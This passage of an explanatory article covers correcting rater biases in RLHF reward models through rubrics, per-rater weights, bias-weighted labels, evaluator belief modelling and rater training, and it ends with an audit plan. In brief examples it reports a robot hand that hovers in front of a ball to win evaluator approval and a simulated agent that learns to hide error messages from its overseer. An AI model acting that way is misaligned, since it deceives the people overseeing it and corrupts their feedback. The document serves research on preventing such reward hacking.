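| Correctness and length, equal weights | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and length, with length weighted 0.6 as much | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Giving length any weight up to almost twice that of correctness is better than giving it none when scoring the original answers, but no weight is best for the padded ones. A developer who chooses the weight by testing on the original answers will therefore keep length as a cue, even though training will soon make it unreliable. It is better to measure completeness directly.

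### Rubrics

A rubric lists the qualities that matter. A person or a language model judges each one separately, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. Yu and Kuncel's hiring data support separating judging from combining, since formulas usually combined the psychologists' ratings better than the psychologists did, even when the formulas weighted the ratings equally.

Equal weights fail when one quality should override the rest. Suppose a rubric for summaries has four items: accuracy, coverage of the main result, clarity and suitable length. The summary with the invented 27% passes everything except accuracy and scores 3. A clumsy but accurate summary passes only accuracy and coverage and scores 2. If the rule instead gives zero to any summary that fails on accuracy, the accurate summary scores higher.

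This rule corrects the weights but does not give the rater better evidence. A rater who hasn't read the paper may well mark the invented figure as accurate, and then the stricter rule makes no difference. The separate verdicts can also share a bias. PRISM participants tended to rate longer answers as more factual, so a rubric that never mentions length could still reward it through the accuracy verdict.

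Some reward models learn to predict ratings of several qualities, such as helpfulness and wordiness, and add up the predictions. Zhang and colleagues object that these ratings are expensive to collect and leave more room for subjective differences between raters. A rubric of specific yes-or-no questions might reduce those differences, though each question still takes time to answer.

### Weights for each rater

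Readable weights still describe the raters as a group and hide their disagreements. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, work at Google DeepMind on a model that shares its features among all raters but gives each rater their own weights:

r_i(x, y) = w_i · φ(x, y)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, φ(x, y) is a list of features that a language model computes, and w_i is the list of rater i's weights. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Training learns the features and weights together, and requires a record of who gave each label. For a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights from that person's choices, using logistic regression as in policy capturing.

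Barreto and colleagues also calculate how well a sample of raters represents the population. Suppose m raters each label n comparisons, and scale the model's loss to lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss in the sample differs from the average loss in the population by at most

[g + √(g² + 18gm(V_w/n + V_b))] / (3m), where g = ln(2/δ)

V_w is the average variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons, and V_b is the variance across raters of each rater's average loss. Collecting more comparisons per rater reduces only the effect of V_w. The table shows the bound for V_w = 0.04, V_b = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

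| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Largest likely difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when every label comes from a different rater. But a developer can learn almost nothing about a rater's weights from a single comparison. To represent the population and also study individuals, the developer could have many raters label a few pairs each and a smaller panel label hundreds.

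To test the model, Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs. The model had to learn its own features from the raters' choices. After seeing ten choices from each of 500 new raters, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given ten choices in a prompt.

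Adjusting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each new rater did not help either, probably because training on pooled labels does little to make a model represent a property on which raters' tastes cancel out. Developers therefore need rater identities from the start and can't simply add personal weights later.

These simulated raters were much easier to model than people. They never contradicted themselves, and in the most varied condition half of them disliked longer responses, compared with perhaps 9% of PRISM participants. Thirty choices were enough for the model to adapt well, but if raters flipped 20% of their verdicts, it would need about 80 to learn as much from close calls. In PRISM, six conversations recovered individual weights only weakly.

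Barreto and colleagues also used public reward models in place of raters, after removing the examples on which these models mostly agreed. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But each reward model reflects many people's preferences, so the experiment still doesn't show that the method works for individuals.

Personal weights also reproduce each rater's mistakes. A rater who trusts confident answers will get a reward model that scores confident answers higher. One compromise would be to let the weights on tone and style vary between people but fix the weight on accuracy for everyone. The architecture allows this because developers can add their own features to the learned ones.

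### Giving doubtful labels less influence

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, adjust the influence of each label instead. They add a multiplier, β, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The developer chooses θ, the value of D at which β is one half, and k, which controls how sharply β falls as D rises past θ. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and a label with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. D depends on the answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a common error keeps their full influence.

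Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger biases. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more probable because it is a special case of the first. The researchers simulated the labels, and in the main experiment three favored the biased answer for every one that favored the correct answer.

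| Training | Correct answers on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Same β for every label | 1.8% |
| β adjusted for likely bias | 67.6% |

When two answers have equal scores, each label pushes the scores apart in proportion to its β. With three biased labels for every correct one, the method scores the correct answer higher only if the correct label's β is more than three times the average β of the biased labels. If the language model can't tell correct labels from biased ones, the answer preferred by the majority scores higher, as usual.

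The results fit this account. The adjustment raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the language model detected with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types it detected with under 55% accuracy.

It is unclear how well this would work on ordinary ratings. Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each bias to correct the detector, and used questions with known answers to help choose k and θ. A developer would rarely know which bias to look for in a given comparison. A preference for length is especially hard to detect this way, because choosing a long answer is often reasonable, and a language model that shares the preference may fail to flag it.

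Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown people to be less rational. This is a good defense for the Linda problem, where the rater would probably accept the correction once it was explained, but it is weaker for matters of taste, where there may be no error to explain.

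### Working out what the rater believed

Sometimes a rater has sensible priorities but is wrong about what happened. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, and evaluators approved because they thought it had succeeded. An ordinary reward model would learn from these approvals to reward hovering in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting the approval to the successful grasp the evaluator believed they saw.

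Their simplest version is linear in the features that the evaluator cares about:

rating = Σ R_k × (amount of feature k that the evaluator believes is present)

true value = Σ R_k × (amount of feature k actually present)

The developer first estimates R_k, the value of each feature, from the ratings and a model of the evaluator's beliefs, then applies those values to the actual features. In lens-model terms, the first step estimates the judge's weights on the cues as the judge perceived them.

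In one of Lang and Forré's examples, the evaluator misses a security vulnerability in code. Suppose, in a simpler version, that the evaluator values working code at 2 and a vulnerability at −5.

| Code | Vulnerability | Does the evaluator notice it? | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | – | 2 | 2 |
| B | Yes | No | 2 | −3 |
| C | Yes | Yes | −3 | −3 |

With only A and B, the ratings contain no information about how the evaluator values vulnerabilities, so even a reward function that favors them would fit the ratings perfectly. With C added, the developer can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 and correct B's value to −3, even though the evaluator never found the problem in B.

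Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings determine the value of every possible behavior. This holds whenever the combinations of features evaluators believe they see cover, in a mathematical sense, the combinations that can occur. In practice, evaluators must notice every important kind of flaw at least some of the time, because no belief model can recover how much a flaw lowers a behavior's value if nobody ever notices it.

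The method also requires knowing how often evaluators notice each flaw. If the developer knows only the average rate, the estimated penalty in this example is

estimated penalty = true penalty × (share noticed / share assumed noticed)

If evaluators notice 20% of vulnerabilities but the developer assumes they notice all of them, the penalty is −1 instead of −5. If the developer assumes 10%, the penalty is −10. When detection is rare, even a small error matters, since assuming 1% when the true rate is 2% doubles the penalty.

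*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an earlier paper on the same idea, proves the more general result that if the feedback leaves no ambiguity, small enough errors in the belief model cause at most proportional errors in the inferred values. The constant of proportionality depends on the evaluator's beliefs and can be very large when the feedback barely determines the values.

The same paper tests belief modeling in four tiny simulations of an agent that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. Ordinary RLHF never led to the best behavior. Using the evaluator's known beliefs led to it in three simulations, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the feedback was ambiguous, and the agent learned to hide error messages.

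Other work on inferring rewards from human behavior is only partly reassuring about the effects of using a wrong model of people. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that small, adversarially chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming people make only random errors did much more damage than the differences between biases.

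An example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) closely resembles the problem with raters. A shopper choosing between two products can't judge the cheaper one on its merits, so they buy the one with flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't realize this will conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, a mistake like this can lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

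For real systems, nobody can write down everything an evaluator believes. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal features to represent the actual behavior, and the features of a less capable or specially prompted version to represent the evaluator's view of it. The developer would fit the values using the features that represent the evaluator's view, then apply them to the features that represent the actual behavior. For the summary of the poetry study, the rater saw only the summary, so the developer would fit the values using features of the summary alone, then apply them to features computed with access to the paper. Lang and Forré have not tested this proposal, and it depends on a model that misses the same things as people.

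### Changing how people judge

Developers can ask people to judge differently instead of correcting for how they judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple delivery game. People learned how the game awards points and then compared short stretches of two routes. They could reasonably judge each stretch by the total points earned along it or by how far it fell short of the best possible decisions, which the researchers call regret.

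The researchers compared three ways of encouraging people to follow a chosen rule:

| Intervention | People in each group | Effect on judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Show the points or regret for each stretch | 39–43 | Clear shift toward either rule |
| Teach people the rule first | 10 | Clear shift toward either rule |
| Change the question | 9 | Small shift, statistically significant only for points |

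The last intervention replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Showing the points or regret is impossible in most real tasks because it requires knowing the person's reward function. The other two interventions are practical. However, the significance tests treat separate judgments by the same person as independent, so with nine or ten people per group they probably overstate the certainty of the results.

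The effects were also hard to predict. In a new game, people taught to use regret did not use it more than a control group did, perhaps because the training was tiring and people already tended to judge by regret. In a version with random events, a question meant to encourage a third rule instead shifted people significantly toward regret. In one case, teaching people to count points made their judgments fit that rule better, but the reward function learned from those judgments performed worse.

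For chatbot answers, the simplest equivalent would be to ask raters which answer has fewer factual errors instead of which is better. Raters may also need to be told which cues are valid, the kind of feedback that seemed to help judges most in the lens-model experiments.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could distinguish the two because they had taught every participant what the game rewarded. Outside such a game, nobody has an independent record of what people really want, and training someone to judge by a rule might change what they want or teach them to hide it. The researchers also suggest that developers might want people to follow a particular rule because it makes the algorithm simpler or more efficient.

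Whether training raters this way is acceptable depends on why the developer is consulting them. Employees who apply a company's standard for accuracy can reasonably expect training in it. If the ratings are meant to represent what the public wants, the same training would create the preferences that the developer is trying to measure. A developer could at least keep a control group that answers a neutral question, publish how the two groups differ, and ask the trained raters afterwards whether they stand by their choices.

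### An audit of raters and their reward model

A team can work out which of these remedies it needs by collecting four kinds of evidence. The sample sizes below are rough suggestions.

To measure how consistent raters are, a team can show them 300 pairs again after several days, with the left and right answers swapped. If they choose the same answer in 75% of the pairs, that figure is accurate to about five percentage points, and no model can match more than 75–85% of single labels. A high figure shows that the raters are consistent, but they may still be wrong. If the figure is low, the team should collect more labels or remove pairs with no real difference.

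To check whether a reward model learned a preference for length from its raters, developers can measure a dozen cues in 5,000 response pairs and fit the same regression to the raters' choices and to the model's. They can then compare the ratios between weights rather than the weights themselves, since the model is more consistent than the raters and its weights therefore tend to be larger overall. If length counts for much more relative to errors in the model than among the raters, the problem arose in training. If the ratios are similar, the model probably learned the preference from its raters, and more labels from the same people won't remove it.

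Researchers can compare raters' stated weights with the weights their choices imply by asking how many extra words would make up for one factual error. If raters say that no number would, but their choices imply 300, they may be unaware of how much they reward length, or they may not see the errors. To find out which, researchers can mark the errors in a random half of the answers and estimate the weights again. If the weight on errors rises sharply, the raters needed better information more than a reminder about their priorities.

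Experts with access to the sources can check 500 pairs, chosen so that the longer answer is worse in half of them. Researchers can then report the accuracy of the raters and the reward model separately for each half. In the earlier example of a shared bias, a perfect copy of the raters' policy would be right about every pair where the longer answer is better and wrong about all the others. An overall score on ordinary pairs would hide most of this difference, because the longer answer is usually better.

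The team should not train on the expert-checked pairs or use them to choose a length penalty or any other weight. Otherwise it will need new expert-checked pairs to test whether the correction worked.
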